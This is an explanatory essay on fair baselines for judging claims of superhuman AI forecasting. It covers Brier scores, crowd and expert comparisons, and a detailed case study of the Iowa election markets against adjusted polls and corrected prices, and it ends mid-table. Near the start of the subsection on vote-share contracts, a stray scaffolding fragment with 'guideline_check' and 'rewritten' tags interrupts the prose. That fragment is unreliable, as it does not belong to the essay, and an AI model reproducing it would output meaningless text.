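# Fair baselines for judging claims of superhuman AI forecasting

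## What it means to say that an AI forecasts better than people

Judgemental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing news, precedent and argument. People use it when there is too little data for a statistical model, such as when predicting whether a truce will hold, whether a president will leave office early, or whether a company will file for a stock-market listing before March. Intelligence agencies, investors and public forecasting websites have relied on human forecasters for such questions for years. More recently, researchers and start-ups have built systems that do the same job in minutes using large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude.

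The writer Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. Twelve days later, Wilson (2026) reported for the forecasting platform Metaculus, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that a team of ten human experts had finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, by a small margin that could easily be due to chance. Both statements can be right because "top human performance" has no agreed meaning.

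### Questions, probabilities and the Brier score

A forecasting question needs an answer that anyone can check afterwards and that people will agree on. Metaculus' *FAQ* contrasts such questions with opinion polls, which ask people for their preferences and often have no right answer.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example question from April 2023, on whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would achieve liftoff before 1 May. A paragraph of background explained that SpaceX had a launch licence and had called off an attempt on 17 April because of a frozen valve. The question also came with a resolution criterion, the rule for deciding the answer. Starship had to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April. Without the word "intact", somebody could argue that a rocket blown off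 its pad had left it. The question opened on 17 April and resolved Yes on 20 April, ten days before its closing date.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average of (f − o)² over all questions. Here f is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on that question if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 on every question by always saying 50%, so 0.25 is the usual baseline for an unskilled forecaster.

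Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% has an expected score of 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and says 50%. No forecast has an expected score lower than 0.21, so forecasters do best by reporting the chance they believe, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. In general, a forecaster who says f about an event with true chance p has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from the event itself, so no skill can remove it, and the second comes from the forecaster's error.

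The first term makes it hard to compare scores across contests. If events each have a true chance of 5%, a forecaster who badly overrates them at 20% still expects a score of 0.07, a third of what a flawless forecaster expects on the 70% questions. A Brier score therefore means little without another forecaster's score on the same questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander's July 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point about hit rates. It argues that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is no achievement, so forecasters can only be compared with each other.

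### The human forecasters

Ordinary members of the public are the weakest opponent in common use. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced *ForecastBench*, a benchmark that gives AI systems new questions about undecided events every two weeks. For a human comparison, they recruited 500 people through Facebook and the survey site Prolific, and each spent an hour on 20 questions from a set of 200. The score for "the public" is based on the median answer to each question, which pools 49 people on average. A typical respondent would almost certainly have done worse, so this baseline is harder to beat than its label suggests.

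Pooling forecasts helps because the Brier score penalizes the square of the error. Suppose three people give 90%, 60% and 30% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, an average of 0.22. The mean of their forecasts is 60%, which scores 0.16. The mean forecast can never score worse than the individual forecasts do on average, and it scores better whenever they disagree. The median doesn't guarantee this but usually brings a similar gain.

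A crowd forecast is any aggregate of many people's forecasts. For yes-or-no questions on its site, Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The result is hard to beat. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus finding that an ensemble of all its forecasters was consistently more accurate than ensembles of only the best 5, 10 or 30.

Traders on a prediction market forecast by buying and selling contracts. Each contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.60 amounts to a 60% forecast (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). In the tournaments that Mellers and colleagues ran, the best polls of forecasters, combined by the best algorithms, often did as well as the prediction markets or better. Many people nonetheless regard a liquid market, one with plenty of active buyers and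 sellers, as the hardest opponent.

Those tournaments also produced the superforecasters. From 2011 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at predicting hundreds of geopolitical events, with accuracy measured by the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project won. Each year it put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers into elite teams. According to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, the experts they consulted disagreed sharply about this step. The elite forecasters kept their lead, although some of the experts had put their earlier success down to luck and expected them to fall back towards the average. In the second year, the pooled forecasts of five teams of 12 beat the accuracy goal that IARPA had set for the fourth year.

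"Superforecaster" is now a trademark of Good Judgment Inc. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, which Hatch wrote for the company, describes superforecasting as a team-based process and says that candidates must answer at least 100 questions on the company's public site before it will consider certifying them. Metaculus' *Pro Forecasters* page offers clients the work of its own elite group, the Pros. Alexander's July essay calls the Pros superforecasters, which Hatch disputes. Metaculus replied that every Pro has forecast on at least 176 resolved questions, that the median Pro has forecast on over 900, and that all of them have ranked in the top 0.1% of the platform. Both companies sell their forecasters' work, and the number of questions answered cannot show which group is more accurate.

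Experts' accuracy also depends on how they work. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of roughly 10 to 15, and the teams were more accurate in each of four years. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* dismisses ForecastBench's 2024 expert baseline as a snapshot of individuals working largely alone, but this understates how much they collaborated. Karger and colleagues gave 39 superforecasters nine days, and about halfway through let them see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss every question. Still, an average of eight forecasters per question over nine days falls well short of a standing team that keeps updating its forecasts until the answer is known.

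### How an AI forecasting system works

An AI forecasting system is built around a language model, usually one that the public can also use. The model's training data end at a fixed date, so the system first searches for newer information. In the design of Halawi and colleagues, the model breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, fetches news articles, discards the irrelevant ones and summarises the rest. It then reasons in writing from those summaries and gives a probability. The system repeats this several times and combines the answers with a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the extremes.

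The instructions can be short, as in the prompt that Metaculus publishes for the bots it runs itself. The model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and finally a percentage. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, since the world mostly changes slowly.

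*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents research the question independently. Each agent is a separate run of the model that chooses its own searches, basing each one on what it has already found. Single runs are erratic, and one may miss the key article while another uses the wrong base rate (how often events of that type happen). When the researchers had a model read all the forecasts and pick a final number, it did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They addressed this with a supervisor agent that looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them.

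Language models hedge. A model may estimate 60% when the true chance is 85%, so one more step applies a formula called Platt scaling to move the final probability away from 50%.

People who build these bots now routinely run a model several times on each question. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that 86% of the winners surveyed after its autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts, and that winners called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the rest. An AI forecast made this way is like a small crowd's forecast, so comparing it with one unaided person's gives the AI the benefit of averaging on top of whatever skill it has.

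Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, and cost him $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. The three forecasts are close, but that doesn't show they are accurate, and nobody can score them for years.

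### What "superhuman" can mean

Several papers in 2024 claimed that language models forecast as well as people or better. In September of that year, FutureSearch published a rebuttal that defined a superhuman AI forecaster as one that beats the crowd forecast consistently, over a large enough number of randomly chosen questions, on a good forecasting platform. A lucky month is therefore not enough, nor is a win on hand-picked questions or on a little-used site. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting, and it admitted a conflict of interest at the start of its post, because much of its work would be obsolete if a simple wrapper around a language model could forecast at a superhuman level. It therefore had a commercial reason to find fault with the papers, but that does not make its definition a bad one.

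Some readers disputed using the crowd as the standard. One commenter objected that the crowd is itself superhuman, so a system could forecast better than nearly everyone alive and still fall short. Another suspected that the crowd was ahead partly because it had more recent news. FutureSearch answered that a few keen individuals do roughly as well as the crowd, and that the papers had themselves claimed that their systems matched or beat it.

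Other sources use different standards. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "superforecaster-level" to mean the level of either the top human experts or the pooled forecast of experts, which are two different benchmarks. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. FutureSearch mentions even stricter tests, such as beating every human and every combination of humans, or beating the financial markets, but sets them aside as impractical.

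So "better than people" might mean at least five things. In the invented example below, one AI system has a Brier score of 0.14, and all its opponents answered the same questions at the same time.

| Opponent | Opponent's Brier score | AI's Brier score | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member of the public | 0.22 | 0.14 | Superhuman |
| Crowd forecast | 0.16 | 0.14 | Superhuman |
| Best single forecaster | 0.14 | 0.14 | Human-level |
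| Expert team | 0.12 | 0.14 | Worse than human |
| Liquid market price | 0.11 | 0.14 | Worse than human |

Real results split in the same way. In ForecastBench's first round, in 2024, the best language model scored 0.122, where lower is better. The public's median scored 0.121 and the superforecasters' median 0.096, so the model was level with the public but well behind the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues' system equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench and trailed the market price on questions from liquid prediction markets, though the two comparisons also used different questions. In the summer 2026 contest that Wilson describes, the two teams finished almost level, but four of the ten Pros individually outranked every bot.

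A comparison depends on more than the choice of opponent. Hatch calls for a direct contest between AI systems and superforecasters, with the same questions, start time, access to information and scoring rules, and with enough questions to matter. Adding the opponent and the time span gives six components: opponent, information, questions, horizon, score and sample. Each can change the conclusion. The model that scored 0.122 could see the crowd's forecast for part of the test, and the best model without that help scored 0.136. Alur and colleagues object that existing benchmarks include chess ratings and podcast rankings, which they consider irrelevant to policy or economics. The horizon, the time between a forecast and the resolution of its question, ranges from a week to ten years on the ForecastBench questions that come from data series. Metaculus ranks forecasters by points relative to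 one another rather than by Brier score. Its spring 2026 comparison of bots and Pros had only 99 questions, so the bots' true standing could have been anywhere from about five points behind the Pros to two points ahead.

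## Iowa election markets against raw and adjusted polls

Researchers argued over a similar claim about election betting long before anyone made it about AI. In one study, a small market at the University of Iowa came much closer to the results of US presidential elections than opinion polls did, and many writers concluded that markets forecast better than polls. Two political scientists, Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien, then showed that the market's advantage disappeared once they allowed for the way poll leads shrink during a campaign. Both studies covered the same market and the same five elections, but the first used the published polls as its baseline, while the second used the election results that those polls implied.

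### Vote-share and winner-take-all contracts

text's absence of one, so none is used.
- The dollar amounts refer to actual money.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Four University of Iowa professors thought of the Iowa Electronic Markets in a bar in 1988, after Jesse Jackson did better in the Democratic presidential primary than the polls had suggested (Murphy, 2024, *Iowa Electronic Markets provide foresight on elections, valuable education to students*). The university's business school still runs the markets for teaching and research. Each trader uses between $5 and $500 of their own money.

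In a vote-share market, a contract pays in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote. The Iowa Electronic Markets' *IEM Prospectus* for the 2000 vote-share market gives an example in which a nominee gets 32.4% of the vote and each of the nominee's contracts pays 32.4 cents. A trader who expects a candidate to get 54% can buy a contract at 50 cents and expect to gain 4 cents by holding it until the election. Such purchases push the price towards the share that traders expect.

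A winner-take-all contract, the usual kind in prediction markets, pays $1 if the candidate wins and nothing otherwise. In the Iowa Electronic Markets, the winner is the candidate who wins the popular vote. The *IEM Prospectus* for the 2000 winner-take-all market says that the Electoral College has no effect on payment, so contracts on Al Gore paid $1 even though George W. Bush became president.

The exchange also sells a bundle of one contract on each candidate for $1 and buys bundles back at the same price. A bundle always pays out $1. If the separate prices added up to $1.04, a trader could buy bundles and sell the contracts individually for a guaranteed profit. Such trades keep the total close to $1.

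The two kinds of contract can have very different prices on the same day. *Iowa Electronic Markets*, by Gruca and Rietz, reports that on 29 September 2024 the Democratic vote-share contract stood at 54.5 cents and the winner-take-all contract at 85.7 cents. Traders expected the Democrats to win the popular vote by nine points and put the chance of defeat at about one in seven.

The markets were tiny. The vote-share market had 155 active traders in 1988 and 790 in 2000, and trading in the 1996 contest totaled $3,628. The traders also didn't resemble the electorate. In 2000, three-quarters were men and a fifth lived in Iowa. Supporters of the market thought this didn't matter, because traders have to predict how everyone else will vote and lose money if they are wrong.

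### The claim that prices beat polls

The main evidence came from Berg, Nelson and Rietz, three Iowa professors who were also directors of the market. For *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (2008), they collected 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They paired each poll with the vote-share price at midnight on the last day of its interviews, before traders could have seen the poll's results.

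Polls include undecided voters but markets do not, so the researchers converted both to two-party shares. A poll with 48% for one candidate, 42% for the other and 10% undecided becomes 53.3% to 46.7%. They then checked whether the poll or the market price was closer to the final two-party vote, counting ties as wins for the poll.

The market price was closer than the poll to the election result in 709 cases, or 74%. It was closer more often than not in every election, from 58% of polls in 1988 to 87% in 1996, although the 1988 lead was small enough to be chance. More than 100 days before the election, its lead was statistically significant in all five years. The average error was 1.82 percentage points for the market and 3.37 for the polls. When the researchers replaced each poll with an average of the latest five, the market was still closer 71% of the time, so noise in single polls could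 not explain much of its lead.

Results like these became widely known. Erikson and Wlezien quote the law professor Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 2005 that the market's judgements had been "far better than professional polling organizations". They found similar statements by economists, political scientists and journalists. Supporters of prediction markets used the Iowa record to argue for markets on other subjects, including terrorism. Gruca and Rietz repeated the 74% figure in their article on the 2024 election.

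Berg and colleagues knew that researchers had ways of correcting polls, but they gave three reasons for using raw polls. They wanted results that would apply to subjects with no long history of surveys. Election researchers did not agree on the best correction. And newspapers print the raw figures, which the public takes as a sign of who will win.

These are good reasons to compare a market with the raw polls reported in newspapers, but they don't support the wider claim that markets forecast elections better than polls can. US presidential elections have a long polling history that any forecaster could use. Disagreement about the best correction is also a weak reason to leave the polls uncorrected if even a crude correction removes most of the error.

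### Turning a poll into a forecast

Erikson and Wlezien (2008) accepted the Iowa team's facts in their reply, *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, but objected that a price and a poll measure different things. A vote-share price in May is a forecast of the November vote, while a poll in May records whom people prefer in May. Suppose the president's party leads by 60% to 40% in a May poll and the market price is 55 cents. The market will probably end up closer, because large early leads nearly always shrink. Everyone who studies campaigns knows this and would not read the poll as a forecast of 60%.

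Rewording the poll question would not solve the problem, because voters cannot report a change of mind they have not yet had. Until about 1940, pollsters asked about the coming election itself. They now ask how people would vote "if the election were held today". Berg and colleagues cite research which found that this change affected how many people said they were undecided but not the split between the two parties.

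Erikson and Wlezien therefore worked out what past polls had implied about past results. They assembled almost all national presidential polls since 1952. For each of the 200 days before an election, they took the latest poll available and fitted a straight line through the pairs of polls and results from earlier elections. The line has the equation

V = a + bP

where P is the share of the president's party in the poll, minus 50, and V is its share of the vote, minus 50. Both shares leave out third parties. The coefficient b gives the part of a lead that usually survives until election day. If b is 0.8, for example, a lead of 10 points should shrink to 8, as Wlezien, Jennings and Erikson, in *The "Timeline" Method of Studying Electoral Dynamics*, explain. The constant a corrects for any general tendency of polls on that day to favour one side.

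Each of the 200 days has its own a and b, because polls predict the result better as the election approaches. In the equations for 2004, b starts below 0.4 and ends at about 0.8. Because b is still below 1 on the last day, a poll lead should be reduced somewhat even then, judging by past elections.

The May example can now go through the formula. The poll has the president's party at 60%, so P is 10. Take 0.4 as a round figure for b in May, and for simplicity let a be zero. Then

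V = 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

and the forecast is 54%. A lead of 20 points in the poll has become a forecast lead of 8. If the party goes on to win 53% of the vote, the raw poll was wrong by 7 points, the market by 2 and the adjusted poll by 1. The market has easily beaten the raw poll and still lost to the forecast that the same poll supports. With the same poll on the day before the election, b would be about 0.8 and the forecast 58%.

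In reality a was above zero for much of the campaign, especially in summer, because early polls tended to understate support for the president's party. If a is 1, the formula gives the president's party 55% when it leads 60–40 and 47% when it trails 40–60, since 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3. It therefore reduces a challenger's lead more than an incumbent's.

A trader could have made the same calculation at the time, because the forecasts for 1988 use only elections from 1952 to 1984, and those for 2004 use only elections up to 2000. Erikson and Wlezien also assumed that a poll became public two days after its interviews ended, and compared it with the market price on that later date. The method's weakness is that each line is based on few elections, nine for 1988 and thirteen for 2004. The formula is also very simple, ignoring the economy, the president's approval rating and every poll except the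 latest.

### Vote-share prices against adjusted polls

Erikson and Wlezien first repeated the Iowa team's comparison and also found the market more accurate than raw polls. The market was closer to the election result on 75% of days, with an average error of 2.41 points, compared with 4.46 for the polls. Both errors are larger than the Iowa team's, probably because Erikson and Wlezien averaged over days, while the Iowa team averaged over polls, which cluster near the election, when markets and polls are both more accurate.

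Adjusting the polls cut their average error from 4.46 points to 2.13, slightly less than the market's. The adjusted poll was closer to the election result than the market price was on 55% of days.

| Election | Market: average error (points) | Raw poll: average error | Adjusted poll: average error | Days when market beat raw poll | Days when market beat adjusted poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.93 | 5.55 | 2.86 | 60% | 28% |
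| 1992 | 5.68 | 7.06 | 4.21 | 67% | 25% |
| 1996 | 1.01 | 5.32 | 1.76 | 92% | 64% |
| 2000 | 0.84 | 3.08 | 1.16 | 88% | 62% |
| 2004 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.79 | 65% | 41% |
| All five | 2.41 | 4.46 | 2.13 | 75% | 45% |

The market was more accurate than raw polls in all five elections, and more accurate than adjusted polls in two, 1996 and 2000. The adjustment made the biggest difference in 1996, when raw polls exaggerated Bill Clinton's lead for months and missed his share of the vote by more than 5 points on average. Adjusting the polls removed two-thirds of that error, though the market was still more accurate.

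Single polls fluctuate because of sampling error, and adjusted polls fluctuate with them, so Erikson and Wlezien also averaged the adjusted polls over seven days. The average error fell to about 1.7 points, roughly 30% below the market's. The weekly average beat the daily price on 63% of days and in every election except 2000, when it lost by a fraction of a point. Averaging the prices over seven days as well made almost no difference.

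These figures are stronger evidence against the market's superiority than for the polls'. The daily adjusted poll leads by only 0.28 points, and that lead comes from the first two elections. From 1996 to 2004 the market's average error was 0.91 points and the adjusted poll's was 1.24. The weekly average does better, but five elections are a very small sample, however many days each contains. The table shows corrections only for the polls, on the ground that a price is already a forecast, but when Erikson and Wlezien also corrected the prices, the polls still did better in four of the five years. Even though the polls' lead is narrow, the 74% figure isn't evidence that the market forecasts better, because a formula with two numbers in it removed the market's lead.

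### From a projected vote to a chance of winning

Winner-take-all markets attracted more trading than vote-share markets, but estimating a candidate's chance of winning is harder than forecasting vote share. The chance that a candidate forecast to get 54% of the vote will win depends on how far such forecasts usually miss.

Erikson and Wlezien took the typical miss from the same historical lines. Past results lie scattered around each line, and the scatter measures how wrong a forecast on that day tends to be. They added an allowance for uncertainty about the slope, which matters more when the current poll is unusually lopsided. If s is the resulting standard error, and misses follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the chance of winning is the part of the curve that lies above 50% of the vote:

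chance of winning = Φ(V / s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard errors into a probability. For the May forecast of 54%, V is 4. If s is 5 points, the forecast is 0.8 standard errors above a tie, and the chance of winning is 79%. If the forecast is still 54% in October, when s has perhaps fallen to 2.5 points, it is 1.6 standard errors above a tie, and the chance is about 95%. The expected vote is the same in both months, so the probability rises only because less can change before the election.

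The market did much worse on this test. In the four elections from 1992 to 2004, the probability from the adjusted polls was closer to the outcome than the market price was on 87% of days, counting the outcome as 1 if the president's party won the popular vote and 0 if it lost. The average distance from the outcome was 0.26 for the adjusted polls and 0.41 for the market, although this way of scoring probabilities favours bold forecasts.

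In 1996 the adjusted polls were closer to the outcome than the market on 99% of days. On average they gave Clinton about a 92% chance of winning (an error of 0.08), while traders gave him about 71% (an error of 0.29). The polls' weakest year was 2000, when they were closer on 70% of days because they had favoured Gore more than the market did for much of the campaign. By the end, neither the polls nor the prices favoured him to win the popular vote, which he narrowly won.

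### Trading on the difference

If market prices already reflected all the information in the polls, nobody could make money by trading on the polls. Erikson and Wlezien tested this with a hypothetical trader who bought one contract every day on whichever candidate the adjusted polls showed to be underpriced.

In the vote-share market this trader earned about 1.4%. A contract cost around 50 cents, and the adjusted polls were about 0.7 points more accurate than the price, so each 50 cents returned about 50.7 cents. The 0.7 points is the weekly average's advantage (2.4 minus 1.7 points). The daily adjusted poll would have earned less.

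In the winner-take-all market, the trader picked the winner 87% of the time and earned 15%. The return was much lower than the success rate because the trader mostly bought favourites, which are expensive. The two figures imply that the trader paid an average of about 76 cents for an 87% chance of a dollar.

Both results assume that the trader's purchases did not move the price. That is a large assumption in a market where only $312 changed hands in the last week of the 1996 vote-share contest. Each account was also limited to a $500 investment, so a trader could not have earned much. The returns are therefore best read as a measure of how far prices were from the polls' better estimate.

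The reverse test checks whether the prices held any information that the adjusted polls lacked. In a betting version of this test, a bookmaker posts the adjusted poll's forecast, say 54%, as a line and offers even odds on whether the real vote will be higher or lower. A gambler bets "higher" whenever the Iowa price is above the line and "lower" whenever it is below. If the prices add no information, the gambler should win half the time.

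The gambler won 58% of the time. Much of that success came from days when the latest poll was an outlier that traders had sensibly ignored. When the bookmaker used the weekly average as the line, the gambler won only 52% of the time.

The price departed from the adjusted poll in the wrong direction on 67% of days in 1988 and 59% in 1992, but on only 23% in 1996 and 20% in 2000. Traders in 1996 expected Clinton to get less of the vote than even the adjusted polls implied, and they were right. So in some years the price contained information that the adjusted polls lacked, but a person watching the market at the time could not have told whether this was one of those years.

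On 14% of days, traders moved in the right direction from the adjusted poll but overshot the result by so much that the poll was closer.

In the winner-take-all market, the reverse test lost money. A gambler who used the market prices to bet against odds set by the adjusted polls mostly bought outsiders. The bets cost an average of 24 cents and won 13% of the time, so they returned an average of 13 cents each.

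### Why the markets erred

Traders can use the polls and any other information, so in theory the market should never do worse than a formula that uses only one poll and the date. Erikson and Wlezien think it did worse because traders held on to beliefs that the polls contradicted. The clearest case is 1992, when the market overrated George H. W. Bush until the last days of the campaign. Traders may have given too much weight to an economic model by Ray Fair, which had an excellent record up to 1988. The model predicted that Bush would win 56% of the two-party vote and was wrong by 11 points.

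Much of the apparent foresight in the Iowa prices came from traders who knew that poll leads fade. In 1988, for example, they rightly ignored a poll that put Michael Dukakis 17 points ahead around the time of his party's convention. The formula makes the same correction automatically, but nobody had applied it to the raw polls, so the market looked better by comparison.

The winner-take-all market's prices also showed the favourite-longshot bias, familiar from horse racing, in which prices are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. Erikson and Wlezien give Bob Dole in 1996 as an example of an overpriced outsider. They compared the two Iowa markets and found that traders were less sure of the winner than their own vote-share prices justified, as if they expected more surprises than campaigns usually bring. This corresponds to too large a value of s in the formula above.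 Such an error can make a market's probabilities poor even when its estimate of the vote is good.

Thin trading may explain some of this. Erikson and Wlezien call Iowa a "toy market" and accept that larger exchanges might become more efficient. They add, fairly, that people had used the Iowa record to show that markets beat polls, so its limits weaken that claim at least as much as their own.

### Comparing forecasts of the same thing

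Four years later, Erikson and Wlezien (2012) summarized the principle in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*. Prices and polls are both percentages, but they measure different things, so a proper comparison first translates the polls into forecasts. The same principle applies to any contest between forecasters. A fair comparison requires two forecasts of the same quantity on the same date. If one of the numbers isn't such a forecast, the evaluator should convert it, using only what people could have known at the time.

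Suppose a president's approval rating is 41%, and the question is whether it will be above 43% in sixty days. A fair baseline uses how often the rating has risen by more than two points over sixty days in the past. If it has done so 15% of the time, the baseline forecast is 15%, and an AI system shows skill only if it beats this kind of baseline over many such questions. Today's rating measures only current opinion, so treating it as a certain "No" would set a baseline that any sensible system could beat.

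The Iowa team's first reason for using raw polls still applies to a survey on a new subject, where there are no earlier surveys or outcomes from which to estimate b. The raw figure may then be the best baseline available, but a forecaster that beats it has shown only that it forecasts better than an uncorrected survey.

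## Correcting both sides, and the elections since 2008

In their 2008 paper, Erikson and Wlezien corrected only the polls in their main comparison, so a supporter of the markets could object that the polls won because they alone had been corrected.

Erikson and Wlezien answered this for the vote-share market by repeating the comparison with discounted prices. The adjusted polls were still closer to the result on 64% of dates. In the winner-take-all market, where the adjusted polls had done best, the main error was the favourite-longshot bias, which they had too few elections to estimate and remove.

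### A friendly bet

In January 2008 Erikson debated the point in public with Justin Wolfers, an economist who studies prediction markets, and the statistician Andrew Gelman.

Wolfers thought that four elections with winner-take-all prices were too few to show which method forecast better. He concluded only that markets beat polls taken at face value and came very close to matching corrected polls. He thought this showed the value of markets, since traders make the corrections for people who lack the time. Like the Iowa team, he defended the comparison with raw polls.

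Gelman did not object to the claim that markets are better than polls, so long as people defined "the polls" sensibly. Parties typically gain 5 to 10 points in the polls after their nominating conventions, although conventions on average provide no information about the result. He thought the popular claim about markets beating polls came mostly from reading such polls as forecasts.

Erikson complained that every spring before an election, the prices stood close to 50–50 even when the polls pointed to the eventual winner. He had also looked for price changes that preceded matching changes in the polls and found none, so he doubted that traders knew anything the polls did not show. Wolfers cited Fred Thompson, a Republican candidate whom traders had written off while he was still doing moderately well in national polls. Erikson replied that his complaint was about the general election campaign,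 not the volatile polls of an early primary.

Wolfers and Erikson agreed to settle the question by comparing state polls with state markets, which would supply around 100 contests across the 2004 and 2008 elections. Wolfers predicted that even uncorrected prices would beat the adjusted polls, and he was even more confident that corrected prices would. Erikson expected the adjusted polls to beat uncorrected prices but conceded that corrected prices might do at least as well as the polls. They made a friendly bet on the outcome, possibly for a bottle of wine.

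### How to correct a price

Rothschild (2009), one of Wolfers's doctoral students, carried out a test of this kind in *Forecasting Elections*. He studied 74 contests from 2008: the presidential race in each of the 50 states and 24 Senate races. He followed them for the last 130 days of the campaign, using winner-take-all prices from the online exchange Intrade.

Rothschild explains the bias with the example of a trader who believes, sixty days before the election, that the Democrat has a 95% chance of winning. A contract that pays $1 if the Democrat wins should be worth 95 cents to this trader. But the exchange charges about 1.5 cents per dollar, and the money will be tied up for two months, so the trader stops bidding at about 85 cents. Some people also get more pleasure from betting on an outsider. Both effects push prices towards 50 cents.

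To undo this, he used the formula

Pr = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns a probability back into a distance in standard errors. For a price of 85 cents, Φ⁻¹(0.85) is 1.04. Multiplying by 1.64 gives 1.70, and Φ(1.70) is 0.955, so the corrected forecast is 95.5%. A price of 60 cents becomes 66%, one of 15 cents becomes 4.5%, and one of 50 cents stays where it is.

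The multiplier of 1.64 came from earlier work by Andrew Leigh, Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, who had estimated it from presidential betting markets between 1880 and 2004. Rothschild calculated from the 2008 results that 2.72 would have worked better, turning 85 cents into 99.8%. He reported this but had to score the market with 1.64, because nobody could have known in June 2008 which multiplier would work best in November. If an evaluator picks the correction after seeing the outcomes, the score partly reflects hindsight. The same is true when an AI system's developers tune its final adjustment on the questions they later report.

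Rothschild also changed how the polls were used. Erikson and Wlezien's method starts from the latest poll, and in some states its estimated chances of winning jumped around the trend by 30 or 40 percentage points from one day to the next. Rothschild replaced the latest poll with a trend line through all the polls so far. He then projected the vote as they had, with coefficients fitted on the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections and the 2004 and 2006 Senate elections.

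He also included the forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, the website Nate Silver launched in March 2008. Silver weighted polls by pollster, sample size and age, adjusted them for national trends, and filled gaps with a regression on demographic and historical data. Silver published these forecasts during the campaign, so hindsight could not have influenced them.

### The ranking reverses again

On average, FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were slightly more accurate than the uncorrected Intrade prices. After the correction, Intrade was more accurate than both FiveThirtyEight and the adjusted polls. The elections, traders and dates were the same in both comparisons, so the correction alone changed the order. In the longer dispute, raw prices had beaten raw polls until the polls were adjusted, and adjusted polls had then beaten raw prices until the prices were corrected.

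The corrected prices did best early in the campaign and in uncertain races. In the presidential contests, their squared errors were significantly smaller than those of both poll-based forecasts until mid-September. Then traders and FiveThirtyEight overreacted to John McCain's rise after the Republican convention, and for a while the simple trend line was the most accurate of the three. Towards the end, the corrected prices were slightly more accurate than FiveThirtyEight, and the trend line was much less accurate than either. In the Senate races, the three were about equally accurate.

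Wolfers was therefore right about corrected prices, and Erikson was right to allow for that possibility. The bolder prediction, that uncorrected prices would beat the poll-based forecasts, was wrong. Uncorrected prices had a small lead, possibly by chance, in the first half of the period and fell behind in the second.

The 74 contests are less evidence than they seem because almost every uncertain race in 2008 broke towards the Democrats or the party out of office, including seven of the nine decided by five points or less. A forecaster who leaned that way would have looked skilled in all of them at once. Rothschild accepts that this makes his standard errors too small. His comparison with FiveThirtyEight also rests on only 14 saved rounds of presidential forecasts, most from late in the campaign.

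### Testing whether a forecast adds information

A less accurate forecast can still be useful. Suppose a poll-based model usually beats the market, but a few traders sometimes hear of a scandal before the public does. Combining the model with the market price would then give better forecasts than the model alone. But if traders copy the model closely, the price can be just as accurate as the model and add no new information.

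An encompassing test distinguishes these cases. The economists Ray Fair, whose model had misjudged the 1992 election, and Robert Shiller developed the approach, and researchers now apply it to AI forecasts and market prices. The evaluator takes past contests with known outcomes and finds the mixture of two forecasts that would have predicted them best. Rothschild fitted the equation

chance of winning = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(price) + c × Φ⁻¹(poll forecast))

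to the chances of the party that already held the office. If the price contains everything useful in the polls, c should be close to zero, because the best mixture ignores the poll forecast. In that case the price "encompasses" it. If b and c are both clearly above zero, each forecast adds something to the other. The equation rescales both forecasts as it goes, so neither can lose merely for being too timid.

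The results are below, with standard errors in brackets. An asterisk marks a coefficient that is significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

| Forecasts in the mixture | All forecasts | Before Labor Day | Uncertain races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Intrade price | 1.25* (0.37) | 1.41* (0.43) | 1.15* (0.36) |
| with adjusted polls | 0.45* (0.21) | 0.27 (0.23) | 0.36 (0.22) |
| Corrected Intrade price | 0.98* (0.42) | 1.17 (0.64) | 0.96* (0.42) |
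| with FiveThirtyEight | 0.85 (0.46) | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.77 (0.50) |

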